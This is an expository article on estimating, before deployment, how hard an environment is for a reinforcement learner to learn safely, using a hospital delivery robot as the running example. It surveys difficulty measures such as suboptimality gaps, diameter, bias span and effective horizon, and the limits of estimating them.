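# Measuring how hard a deployment environment is to learn safely before deploying

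## What it means to measure the difficulty of safe learning in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. Many such systems finish learning before release, but others keep learning in use and make some of their mistakes around real people and equipment. The number and severity of these mistakes depend partly on the system and partly on its deployment environment, meaning the people, machines and conditions it encounters in use and how they respond to it. A clumsy system does less damage in an empty warehouse than in a crowded emergency department. Measuring the difficulty of safe learning in advance means estimating, before full deployment, how much experience a system will need in a particular environment and how much harm it may do while gaining it.

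Suppose a delivery robot starts work in a new hospital, carrying blood samples, medicines and linen between the wards, the laboratory and the stores. It has a floor plan, but no information about which doors jam, when the elevators fill up, or how the nurses on each ward will react to it.

### The terms, in one hospital

Researchers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The robot's state might record its location, battery charge, load and the hour. Its actions might be to go through the next door, wait, call the elevator or turn back. An attempt to get through the double doors by the emergency department might succeed nine times in ten at night and six times in ten at noon. Each on-time delivery earns one point. Anything the state does not record appears as randomness. For example,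 if the state does not record fire drills, the effect of a drill looks like a series of chance failures to get through doors.

Working robots have used models of this kind. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that ran for weeks at a time in an office building and a care facility for the elderly. Each robot had a map of places joined by passages, and its MDP included the probability of getting through each passage and the expected duration. The robots logged each attempt and updated both numbers.

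A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and "at noon, go round by the service elevator" could be part of one. If the robot knew every probability in the MDP, it could calculate the best policy and would have nothing to learn. In the learning problem, as set up in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022), the robot does not know these probabilities and has to find out by acting.

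Two yardsticks measure how long that takes and what it costs. Suppose the robot can reach the laboratory by two routes. The main corridor gets it there on time in 80 percent of trips and the service elevator in 90 percent. A robot that starts out ignorant of this needs about 70 trips on each route to pick the better one with 95 percent probability. Those 140 trips are, for this robot, the sample complexity of the problem: the number of observations needed to find a good policy with a stated probability. Regret is the total reward lost along the way, compared with the best allowed policy. Every trip by the main corridor gives up a tenth of a punctual delivery on average, so 70 of them cost about seven. Over N episodes (an episode being one run from start to reset, here a shift) the regret is

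R(N) = Σ [J(π*) − J(πₙ)],

where J is the expected reward of a policy, π* is the best allowed policy and πₙ is the one the robot uses in shift n. Conserva and Rauber note that a learner judged by sample complexity alone can afford to explore more aggressively, because the rewards it forgoes do not count against it.

Nothing so far keeps the robot from running into people. Its designers could subtract points for each collision, but then enough fast deliveries would offset one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives several reasons why safety is more than another reward term: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and there may be no smooth penalty that captures it. Designers therefore usually track a cost separately from the reward. Each contact with a person, or each minute spent in the way of a stretcher, adds to this cost,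 and a safety constraint limits its expected value. In the version that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the learner tries to keep its regret low while every πₙ stays within the limit. The robot may therefore deliver badly while it learns, as long as it stays safe.

A hard constraint is a limit that applies in every episode, including during learning. It still restricts an average, so a policy can satisfy a limit of one contact per thousand shifts even if it touches someone on its first shift.

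According to Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, a learner that starts with no information will inevitably break the safety constraint. They therefore assume that it starts with a baseline policy that its operators already know is safe, though it may perform poorly. *DOPE* (2021), which presents another algorithm for safe exploration, makes the same assumption. Huang and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because many engineering fields already use solutions with a safe record, and a learner can also imitate human experts. The baseline's safety margin, which is how far it stays under the constraint's limit, determines how freely the learner can try other things.

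Whether the obvious baseline for the hospital robot, creeping along and stopping whenever a person comes near, is safe depends on the building. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, describes a narrow hospital corridor where approaching stretchers take up the usable width and move faster than the robot. If the robot stops, it is in their way, and if it backs off down the corridor, they catch up with it. The safe action is to turn into a side room and wait. Anyone who certifies "stop when in doubt" as the baseline is therefore claiming that stopping is safe in the corridors of a hospital where the robot has never been.

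### Four quantities that are easily confused

Someone who asks whether a hospital will be difficult for a robot may be asking how hard the environment is to learn, how much harm is possible in it, how capable the learner is, or how well a finished system performs. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

If the main corridor's punctuality in the two-route example rises from 80 to 88 percent and nothing else changes, the robot needs about 1,300 trips on each route, instead of 70, to identify the better one with the same confidence. Learning has become harder even though the people in the corridors, the robot's way of learning and the best result it can reach, 90 percent, are all the same. A statement of difficulty also has to include how good the final policy must be, because an operator content with 88 percent could use either route and the robot would have nothing left to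 learn. Conserva and Rauber call this property of an environment "hardness". They divide it into the difficulty of reaching all the states and the difficulty of deriving a good policy from what one has observed there. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) keeps this division.

The harm from a collision can differ between two wings even when every probability and reward is the same. Suppose the robot shares the corridor with linen carts in one wing and with patients returning from surgery in the other. It needs the same number of trips to learn either wing, but a collision means a dent in the first and perhaps a broken hip in the second. A similar robot on a street can also hurt people it never touches. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that in Tallinn in October 2026 a delivery robot entered a crosswalk against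 a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Harms differ in permanence as well as size, and some are traps, which no later action can undo.

Capability is a property of the learner. If one robot in a hospital learns each door separately and another notices that all the double doors jam at shift change, the second might need a tenth as many trips. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence roughly as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, measures that efficiency by counting the actions a system needs to solve a game the first time it plays. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reasons in *ARC-AGI-3* that fewer actions also mean less exposure to hazards. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the count weighs all actions equally, so a learner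 that takes ten reckless actions scores better than one that takes twenty careful ones, even though the careful one would be preferable in a hospital.

A vendor could also skip the learning, study the building and hard-code the service elevator route. That robot is 90 percent punctual from its first morning. If the vendor hard-codes the main corridor instead, the robot is 80 percent punctual, in the same hospital, with the same hazards and the same unused ability to learn. Chollet distinguishes a "skill program", a frozen version of what a system can do at one task, from the system that produced it, and warns that developers can produce skill with enough prior knowledge or training data. A hospital can therefore infer very little from a smooth demonstration of a finished robot about what will happen when the hospital moves the laboratory to another floor and the robot has to learn again.

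In practice nobody observes these quantities separately, because the number of late deliveries and bumps in a trial depends on both the building and the robot. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of language models, where an average score depends on both the test and the system. It rates the demands of tasks and the abilities of systems separately, on common scales. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, one can predict that the system will fail because its second ability is too low. A hospital needs the same kind of separation to judge whether a different robot would do better in its corridors, and a manufacturer needs it to decide where to send the same robot next.

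### Measuring is already exposure

The robot's designers can't learn how often the doors by the emergency department fail at noon without sending a robot through them at noon. Measuring an environment's properties requires data from that environment, and the robot collects that data by doing the thing whose risk the designers want to measure.

The STRANDS robots provide an example of such data. In their 2015 deployments, Hawes and colleagues counted 325 recovery attempts after something pressed a robot's bumper and 1,700 after a robot failed to find a path. A pressed bumper cut the drive, so the robot had to ask people nearby to push it free. The robots learned which passages to avoid partly by getting stuck in them.

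The same problem arises in theoretical work. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that begins with an estimation phase. With high probability, every policy it runs after that phase satisfies the safety constraint, but the policies it runs during the phase may violate it. The bound on total violation therefore counts only the estimation episodes, and equals their number multiplied by the largest violation possible in one episode.

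An advance estimate is useful only if making it does less harm, or carries less risk, than the learning it is meant to inform. Suppose the robot needs 1,000 trips to learn the hospital and touches somebody once in every 100 trips, on average, while it learns. That makes ten contacts in total. A pilot (a small trial run before the full one) of 900 trips would lead to nine of those contacts, and the learning would be nearly over by the end of it. A pilot of 50 trips would lead to half a contact on average and leave time to act on the result by lowering the robot's speed, keeping it out of some wards or not deploying it at all.

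This circularity is less of a problem than it looks for two reasons. The robot also learns from the pilot trips, so they are useful beyond measuring difficulty, and the operator needs only an estimate good enough to choose among a few options. It is more of a problem in another way, because the low-risk trips tend to be unrepresentative. Fifty trips through the basement at night risk hardly anything, but the operator learns only about the basement at night.

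### Where an advance estimate can come from

One way to measure difficulty in advance is to calculate it. An analyst with a complete MDP can compute, for example, how many steps the robot will need on average to get between the two places that are hardest to travel between. This harms nobody because no robot has to move. But the calculation assumes the model is right, and learning was necessary because the model was unknown. A floor plan supplies corridors and distances, but the failure rate of a door at noon has to come from data or a guess. The method also requires a model small enough for the theory to cover. Conserva and Rauber point out that there are many measures of hardness for environments with a finite list of states and actions, but no theory for very large ones outside a few restricted settings.

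A small sample of the real environment, such as a pilot, replaces the guess with observations, but the sample may not resemble the rest of the environment. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. The post-partum units worked it into their routine. In the medical units, people had little tolerance for interruptions, the robot's path was often blocked by traffic and clutter, and the staff resisted it. Anyone who had piloted the robot only in the post-partum units would have been too optimistic about the rest of the hospital. A short pilot can also mislead, because nurses who step aside for a new robot in its first week may have stopped doing so by the tenth.

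The remaining source is a stand-in for the real environment, such as a simulator for a robot, an animal for a patient, or recorded traffic for a new version of a program. Testers who use one assume that it preserves whatever matters for learning. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, built a simulated hospital from 33,079 real transport requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg. The records give routes and request times but lack completion times, staffing, contents, priorities and deadlines, so the researchers had to assume or synthesise these. Their simulation also leaves out obstacle avoidance, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, and encounters with pedestrians. It may be adequate for their question, which jobs to give to robots and which to people, but it would be a poor way to measure how often a learning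 robot collides with patients. The recorded requests also stay the same whatever the robot does, whereas a real ward may stop requesting a robot that has served it badly.

Wendl and colleagues state the assumption openly and build on it. They allow a simulator to supply the safe starting policy if the gap between simulator and reality has a known bound, meaning that for every state and action, the real dynamics stay within a stated distance of the simulated ones. A policy that satisfies the constraint in every environment within that distance will then also satisfy it in the hospital. But someone still has to supply the bound, and getting one that is better than a guess requires some trips through the real corridors.

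## Measures of how hard an environment is to learn

A difficulty measure is a number that bounds or predicts how much experience it takes to learn an environment. Theorists have proposed many that an analyst with a complete MDP of the hospital can use, mostly as by-products of proofs about how fast algorithms learn. Most of them cover only one of the two efforts that Conserva and Rauber distinguish, which are reaching the states where there is something to learn and telling good actions from bad ones once there.

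### Telling good actions from bad

The basic measure of how hard it is to tell actions apart is the suboptimality gap. Let V*(s) be the total reward the robot can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible, and let Q*(s,a) be the total it can expect if it first takes action a and only then acts as well as possible. The gap of action a is

Δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a).

The gap is zero for the best action and positive for every worse one. If the service elevator averages 0.9 punctual deliveries per trip and the main corridor averages 0.8, the corridor has a gap of 0.1.

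Small gaps take many trips to detect because the error in an average shrinks slowly. When each trip scores either 0 or 1, the average of n trips typically misses the true rate by as much as 0.5/√n. After 100 trips that error is about 0.05, which is half of a gap of 0.1, and the robot can begin to tell which route is better. If the gap is 0.01, the robot needs 10,000 trips to bring the error down to half the gap. The number of trips needed therefore grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap.

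Regret grows more slowly, because a trip by a slightly worse route loses only slightly more. A hundred trips with a gap of 0.1 lose 10 deliveries, and 10,000 trips with a gap of 0.01 lose 100. Each inferior action adds regret on the order of 1/Δ, so the sum of 1/Δ(s,a) over all inferior actions measures the difficulty of the whole environment. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* that for any choice of gaps, there is an environment in which regret eventually grows at least in proportion to this sum multiplied by the logarithm of time. The result applies to every algorithm whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero in all environments.

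Regret guarantees that must hold in the worst possible environment grow with √K, where K is the number of episodes. *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) describes these guarantees as conservative, since regret can be much smaller when the best action in each state is better than the rest by a clear margin. Logarithmic growth is much slower, since log K grows by half between episode 10,000 and episode 1,000,000, while √K grows tenfold.

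The sum of inverse gaps can overstate difficulty when a learner only has to end up with a nearly optimal policy. An action with a gap of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum, while one with a gap of 0.1 adds 10, but Conserva and Rauber point out that an environment full of tiny gaps is easy for such a learner. They also note that almost every measure of this type stays the same when rewards become noisier, although noise makes averages settle more slowly. An alternative, the environmental value norm, is the largest standard deviation of the next state's value over all states and actions. It does reflect randomness in which state comes next, but Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Bad-Policy Density* that it is zero in every deterministic environment, however hard that environment is to learn.

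### Reaching the states that matter

The diameter of an environment is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, for a traveller who already knows the best way:

D = max over s₁ ≠ s₂ of min over π of E[steps from s₁ to s₂ under π].

If a door on the only route to the stores opens on one attempt in a hundred, the robot needs 100 attempts on average to get through, so the diameter is at least 100. In an environment with diameter D, S states and A actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT) over T steps.

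The definition of diameter does not include rewards, so the diameter is still at least 100 even if the stubborn door leads only to a cupboard from which the robot never has to fetch anything. Conserva and Rauber looked for the effects of this omission in small grid worlds, using their Colosseum package. In one experiment, they raised the probability that the environment replaces the learner's action with a random one. The diameter rose much more steeply than the regret of a well-tuned learner, because the randomness made places harder to reach but also made the learner's choices matter less. When they enlarged the grid instead, the diameter grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, and regret grew faster.

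Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the cost of a bad state is the reward a learner loses while recovering from it, which may be small even if the way back is long. They measure this with the optimal bias span. Let g* be the average reward per step that the best policy earns in the long run. The bias of a state, h*(s), is the expected total of (reward − g*) over all later steps when the best policy starts from s, and the span is

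sp(h*) = max over s of h*(s) − min over s of h*(s).

Suppose the robot normally completes one delivery every five steps, and the worst place it can start is the far end of a closed wing, 50 steps from any work. If it starts there, it makes 10 fewer deliveries, so the span is about 10 even though the diameter is at least 50. If it could deliver something on the way back, the span would be smaller.

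With rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) proves that, in an environment with S states, A actions and span sp(h*), a learner can find a policy within ε of the best average reward from about S·A·sp(h*)/ε² samples. No method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For 1,000 states, four actions, a span of 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about four million samples. The result assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state at any time. A simulator allows this, but a robot in a real hospital has to travel to a state before it can sample an action there.

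The diameter and the bias span can both depend on events too rare for anyone to have noticed. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an example with one adjustable number, p. If p is above zero, the diameter and the bias span are both 1/p, and the best policy earns an average of 1 per step. If p is zero, the diameter is infinite, the span is 1/2, and the best policy earns an average of 1/2 per step. An environment where p is one in a million would look identical to one where p is zero for a very long time. The paper proves that a learner without prior knowledge cannot both be efficient in general and achieve logarithmic regret where the diameter is infinite.

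An analyst can combine the two kinds of effort by dividing each action's 1/Δ² by the probability of reaching the state where it is available. If the robot reaches a junction once in 50 shifts and the gap there is 0.1, it needs 5,000 shifts to collect the 100 observations. The "gap-visitation complexity" works roughly this way, and Conserva and Rauber describe it as a first step towards a complete measure. It applies only to environments with fixed-length episodes, and nobody has an efficient way to compute it.

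Abel and colleagues define bad-policy density as the fraction of all fixed policies whose expected reward is at or below a chosen threshold. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 such policies. If 1,000 of them are at or below the threshold, the density is about 0.98, and someone guessing policies at random would need about 43 tries on average to find a good one. The density depends heavily on the threshold. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as environments grow. The density can also stay the same when a designer adds intermediate rewards that make learning much easier.

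### The effective horizon

Intermediate rewards matter a great deal for the algorithms people use in practice. PPO and DQN, two standard methods of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks), explore largely by acting at random. With A actions and T steps, there are A^T possible action sequences, and in the worst case, where only one earns a reward, a learner may have to try about half of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, this worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN each need fewer than 1.5 million.

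Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property of environments that would explain this. They found that in about two thirds of the benchmark environments they studied, a player could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would pay best if all later actions were random. They built a simple algorithm on this observation and named it Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It works as follows:

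1. At the first step of the episode, list every sequence of k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes, taking the k actions and then acting at random until the end. These are the random rollouts.
3. Average the total reward for each sequence, and permanently adopt the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Go on to the next step, replaying the adopted actions to get there, and repeat until all T steps have an action.

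The number k is the depth of the lookahead. The algorithm makes T choices, tries A^k sequences for each, plays m episodes per sequence and takes T steps in each episode, so it uses T²A^k·m steps in total. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the total can also be written as

T²A^H, where H = k + log_A m.

The exact value of the effective horizon, H, comes from choosing the k that minimizes it, with m just large enough for GORP to find an optimal policy at least half the time.

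In an environment with ten steps and three actions available at each, there may be only one sequence of actions that earns a reward. After the correct first action, random play then completes the sequence on average once in 3⁹ = 19,683 rollouts. GORP therefore needs thousands of rollouts for each action, H is close to the full ten steps, and the search takes millions of steps. A deeper lookahead does not help, because each extra step triples the number of sequences to test while cutting the rollouts needed for each to a third.

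Suppose the states and actions stay the same, but each correct action earns one point until the first mistake. A correct first action then always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so a single rollout of each action is enough to identify the correct one. H is 1 and the search takes 10² × 3 = 300 steps. The diameter is the same in both versions because only the rewards differ. H also stays at 1 if all the points come at the end of the episode, since the rollouts run to the end.

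To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 environments without randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They ran PPO and DQN on each for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. They then compared the number of steps each algorithm needed with the numbers predicted from several theoretical bounds.

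| Bound | Rank correlation (PPO / DQN) | AUROC (PPO / DQN) | Typical factor of error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, from A and T alone | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 72 billion |
| Covering length: episodes of random play needed to try everything | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 6.3 million |
| Planning window: steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 110,000 |
| States × actions × steps, for systematic explorers | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 20 |
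| Effective horizon, T²A^H | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 31 |

AUROC here is the probability that a bound is lower for a randomly chosen environment the algorithm solved than for one it failed to solve, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The effective horizon had the best rank correlation and AUROC. It predicted PPO's results about as well as DQN's results did, and the rank correlation between DQN's and PPO's results was 0.77. The bound for systematic explorers was slightly closer in absolute terms but ranked environments poorly.

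The correlations cover only the environments that the algorithm being tested solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. The measure was also worse at predicting how much extra intermediate rewards would speed up learning. Across 77 modified grid worlds, its correlation with the actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window predicted the change better, with a correlation of 0.70.

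The larger obstacle for anyone planning a deployment is that the calculation requires a complete table of what every action does in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues built these tables with a program that visited every state of each environment, up to tens of millions of states, and they had to shorten some games to keep the tables from becoming too large. Anyone who already had such a table would have nothing left to learn about the environment. The 2023 test therefore explained why known algorithms had succeeded or failed on known games. Whether data from an unfamiliar environment could replace the table is a separate problem.

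Real environments also involve chance, so replaying the same actions does not lead back to the same state. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined a version that does not refer to GORP:

H̄ = min over k of [k + log_A(1/Δₖ²)].

Here Δₖ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action when the learner looks k steps ahead and assumes random play afterwards, and k ranges over the depths at which choosing actions this way is optimal. As before, the 1/Δ² term accounts for the experience needed to tell actions apart. With ten actions and a lookahead of one step, a gap of 0.1 gives H̄ = 3 and a gap of 0.01 gives H̄ = 5, so the smaller gap again requires a hundred times as much experience.

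The idea was tested on BRIDGE environments with a 25 percent chance, at every step, of repeating the previous action. SQIRL, an algorithm designed for environments with this kind of randomness, explores at random and uses a neural network to generalise from what it has seen. It succeeded in 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and in none of those where both failed. This is indirect evidence for the measure, since it compares algorithms with one another.

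### The same environment, seen differently

All the measures so far describe an environment's states, which a learner may never observe directly. The hospital robot might receive its position as coordinates, or it might have to work out its position from a camera image. The MDP is identical in both cases, and so are the gaps, diameter, bias span and effective horizon.

*On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* tests how the type of observation affects how hard an environment is to learn. It introduces Pharos, a library that lets researchers keep an environment fixed and change only what the learner observes. The researchers trained DQN on many variants of four games, once with images and once with a list of numbers that fully described the state. DQN had more regret with images in a simple grid world, but more regret with the list of numbers in versions of Freeway and Breakout,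 which have millions of states. So neither kind of observation is easier in general. The paper suggests that a long list describing many separate objects suits neural networks badly, but the researchers had no tool that could confirm this.

They then tried to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon, the gaps and the diameter, together with the type of game and of observation. A single linear model of all the data explained 9 percent of the variation. Separate models explained about 60 percent when DQN received numbers and 30 percent when it received images. Within one small game, Frozen Lake, the three measures predicted regret very well, and the model explained 96 percent of the variation. Within Freeway, only the type of observation had a statistically significant effect.

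This seems to conflict with the BRIDGE results, but BRIDGE ranked environments by the time to an optimal policy and left out failures, while the Pharos study tried to fit the amount of regret, failures included, with a linear formula. The Pharos study also covered only four types of game. Conserva and Rauber had earlier reported that learners with neural networks did worse in environments with a larger diameter or value norm. In their benchmark, each state came with a vector that identified it uniquely. This is consistent with the better results for numerical observations in Pharos.

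Theory gives a reason to expect such trouble. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies environments whose underlying behaviour is simple but reaches the learner through complex observations. It proves that most of the well-studied kinds of learnable environment become intractable when observed this way, but also identifies a condition under which learning remains feasible.

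The eluder dimension is one of two more general measures that take account of how a learner generalises. It applies to a set of functions that the learner considers possible, such as all the ways in which delay might depend on floor and hour. An observation is redundant if any two functions in the set that nearly agree on all the earlier observations must also nearly agree on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no observation is redundant. The dimension is about three if delay is a weighted sum of floor and hour plus a constant, and 240 if delay can take any value for each combination of ten floors and 24 hours. It can be exponentially large for even a shallow neural network, so by this measure nearly every environment in which people use such networks would count as practically impossible to learn.

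The decision-estimation coefficient treats learning as a game. The learner has a current estimate M̂ of its environment and chooses a random mixture p of policies, and an opponent then chooses the true environment M from a set of candidates. The value of the game is

min over p, max over M, of E[J_M(π*_M) − J_M(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̂(π))],

where J_M(π) is the expected reward of policy π in M, π*_M is the best policy there, D is a distance between what the learner would observe in M and what it expects from M̂, and γ sets the price of information. The coefficient is high when the learner can suffer large losses without finding out that its estimate is wrong. It applies to almost any problem of learning by acting, but the authors of the Pharos study consider it intractable to compute in practice.

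### Does difficulty belong to the environment or to the pair?

The eluder dimension depends on what the learner considers possible, so it is not a property of the environment alone. The main support for the opposite view, that an environment has a difficulty of its own, comes from lower bounds. For example, a robot that knows nothing about two routes cannot tell a punctuality of 0.90 from 0.89 in 20 trips, whatever algorithm it uses. If difficulty is a property of the environment, an operator can measure it once for a building and use the result for any robot.

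Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, tried to measure difficulty in this sense without a complete table. They repeatedly gave a neural network random weights, let each version act without training, and recorded the scores. Policy information capacity (PIC) is how much information the weights provide about the score. If PIC is high, the choice of policy strongly and predictably affects the score, and the task should be easy. A variant, POIC, replaces the score with whether the behaviour was optimal. Furuta and colleagues described both measures as independent of the learning algorithm, and found that they tracked the results of trained algorithms on common benchmarks better than the alternatives did.

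PIC and POIC both did badly in a newer test. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) used simulated robot arms whose relative difficulty was clear from control theory, and confirmed the order by training a standard algorithm on them. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, but PIC rated the two-joint arm the easiest of three when the arms earned rewards for getting closer to the target. POIC rated the two-joint arm easier with a reward only on arrival than with rewards for getting closer, although the standard algorithm failed on the arrival-only version without extra help. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that the measures fail because they use random networks, which never learn and so provide no information about how hard it is to explore.

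Better evidence that tasks have a difficulty of their own comes from tests of language models. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, collected results for 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks. They gave each agent an ability score (θ) and each task a difficulty score (β), and modelled the probability of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). These scores separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.72 if every task had the same difficulty. So to a large extent, the same tasks were hard for all the agents. But the agents used skills they already had, and a task can be hard to perform without being hard to learn. The difficulty scores also came from observed results. When Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict them from task descriptions, the rank correlation was 0.40, and 0.23 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen.

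Difficulty depends on the learner as well as the environment. The lower bounds assume that the learner starts out ignorant, but a robot that has worked in fifty hospitals and knows that service elevators usually beat main corridors may need no trials. Even among learners that start out ignorant, the order of difficulty can change. In the Colosseum benchmark, Conserva and Rauber compared two groups of environments, one of which had random disturbances that kept moving the learner about. The group with disturbances was harder for Q-learning, a classic algorithm that updates its estimate for each action separately. Its average normalised regret was 0.85 with the disturbances and 0.38 without them. The same group was easier for UCRL2, which builds an explicit model of the environment and explores it systematically, and which had an average of 0.17 with the disturbances and 0.28 without them.

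The effective horizon can partly account for the learner's starting point. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan showed this by replacing random play in the rollouts with a policy learned from human data or from a similar environment. For language models, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds a lower limit on the computing time that reinforcement learning needs. This limit depends on how likely the model already is to produce nearly optimal responses, but the amount of data needed does not depend on that likelihood in the same way.

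In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) define the "learnability" of a task only relative to a given model, algorithm, reward and training budget. They trained a small language model on 2,048 mathematics problems and tracked its success on each one. Among problems with the same initial success rate, the model improved steadily on some and stayed flat or got worse on others. They then trained the same model again on different selections of problems that had 256 problems in common. Those 256 mostly fell into the same categories both times (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Difficulty for a particular pair of model and task can therefore be stable enough to be worth measuring, even if it doesn't predict difficulty for another model.

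A hospital about to deploy a particular robot needs to know how hard the hospital is for that robot to learn. Measures of the environment alone assume a hypothetical learner that knows nothing, which the hospital will never deploy. They are more useful for comparing buildings for the same robot, as long as the robot observes each building in the same way.

### Harm is missing from all of them

None of these measures counts the harm a learner does while it learns, so each gives the same value for the wing with linen carts and the wing with surgical patients.

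Subtracting harm from the reward does not make the sum of inverse gaps a good measure of how hard an environment is to learn safely. An action that injures someone nearly every time would have a very large gap, so the robot would need few trials to reject it. The action would add little to the sum, and the hospital would count as easier to learn than one where the worst mistake is taking a slow corridor.

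The definitions also assume that the agent can act in ways a safety constraint forbids. GORP's rollouts consist mostly of random actions, which no hospital would permit in a corridor full of patients. The diameter uses the fastest route between two places, even if people are in the way. If the constraint closes the corridor past the emergency department, the robot may have to take a much longer route, and it may be unable to reach some of the wards it has to learn about.

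## Whether difficulty can be estimated with less data than learning needs

The diameter, the bias span and the other measures describe a complete MDP, so an operator who has only a sample of the environment has to estimate them. Depending on the measure, estimation can take much less data than learning, or much more.

### The bias span

The bias span seems the natural number to estimate, because the number of samples a learner needs is proportional to it. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2023) gives the first method to achieve this scaling, but the method also needs the span as an input. It plans ahead by roughly the span divided by the permitted error ε, which is about 100 steps for a span of 10 and an ε of 0.1. If the operator enters too small a span, the learner may plan too few steps ahead to find a good policy, and if the span is too large,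 the learner collects more data than it needs.

In *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024) asked whether a learner could estimate the span from data instead. They required an upper bound that exceeds the true span by at most a chosen tolerance, with at least about 99 percent confidence. They proved that no function of the number of states, the number of actions and the true span bounds the number of samples this takes. For any sample budget, some environment with three states, two actions and a span of 1/2 needs more samples.

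Their example can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose the robot can work in the pharmacy, where it earns 1/2 per step, or in the laboratory, where it earns R per step on average. It can get from the laboratory to the pharmacy in one step. To go the other way, it must first take a step to reach a door, which opens on each attempt with probability p. It earns nothing while it is moving or waiting.

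Let p be 0.01. If R is 0.49, the best long-run policy is to work in the pharmacy. A robot that starts elsewhere loses one step's earnings, so the span is 1/2. If R is 0.51, the best policy is to work in the laboratory. A robot that starts in the pharmacy then needs 101 steps on average to get there and gives up 0.51 at each of them, so the span is about 51.5. In general,

span = 1/2 if R < 1/2, and span = R(1 + p)/p if R > 1/2.

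To bound the span, the robot therefore has to find out whether R is above or below 1/2. After 2,500 steps in the laboratory, its average typically differs from R by 0.01. The robot needs about 250,000 steps to be as certain when R is 0.499 or 0.501 as it is after 2,500 steps when R is 0.49 or 0.51. R can be even closer to 1/2, and the robot then needs more steps.

The span is hard to estimate because it depends on the best policy, and a tiny change in R changes which policy is best. The rarity of the door's opening isn't the cause, since the robot could know p exactly and still face the same problem. The estimator fails in the easy environment, where the span is 1/2 but nobody can rule out 51.5.

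In the full proof, Tuynman and colleagues choose the environments' parameters to fit a given sample budget and tolerance. They make ε so small that the budget allows too few samples to distinguish an R of 1/2 − ε from one of 1/2 + ε. They then set p to (1/2 + ε)/(tolerance − ε), which makes the two spans differ by exactly the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 and an ε of 0.01, p is about 0.051 and the spans are 0.5 and 10.5. If an algorithm stopped early and correctly reported a small span in the first environment, its data would be nearly as likely in the second, so it would incorrectly report the small span there more often than its confidence level permits.

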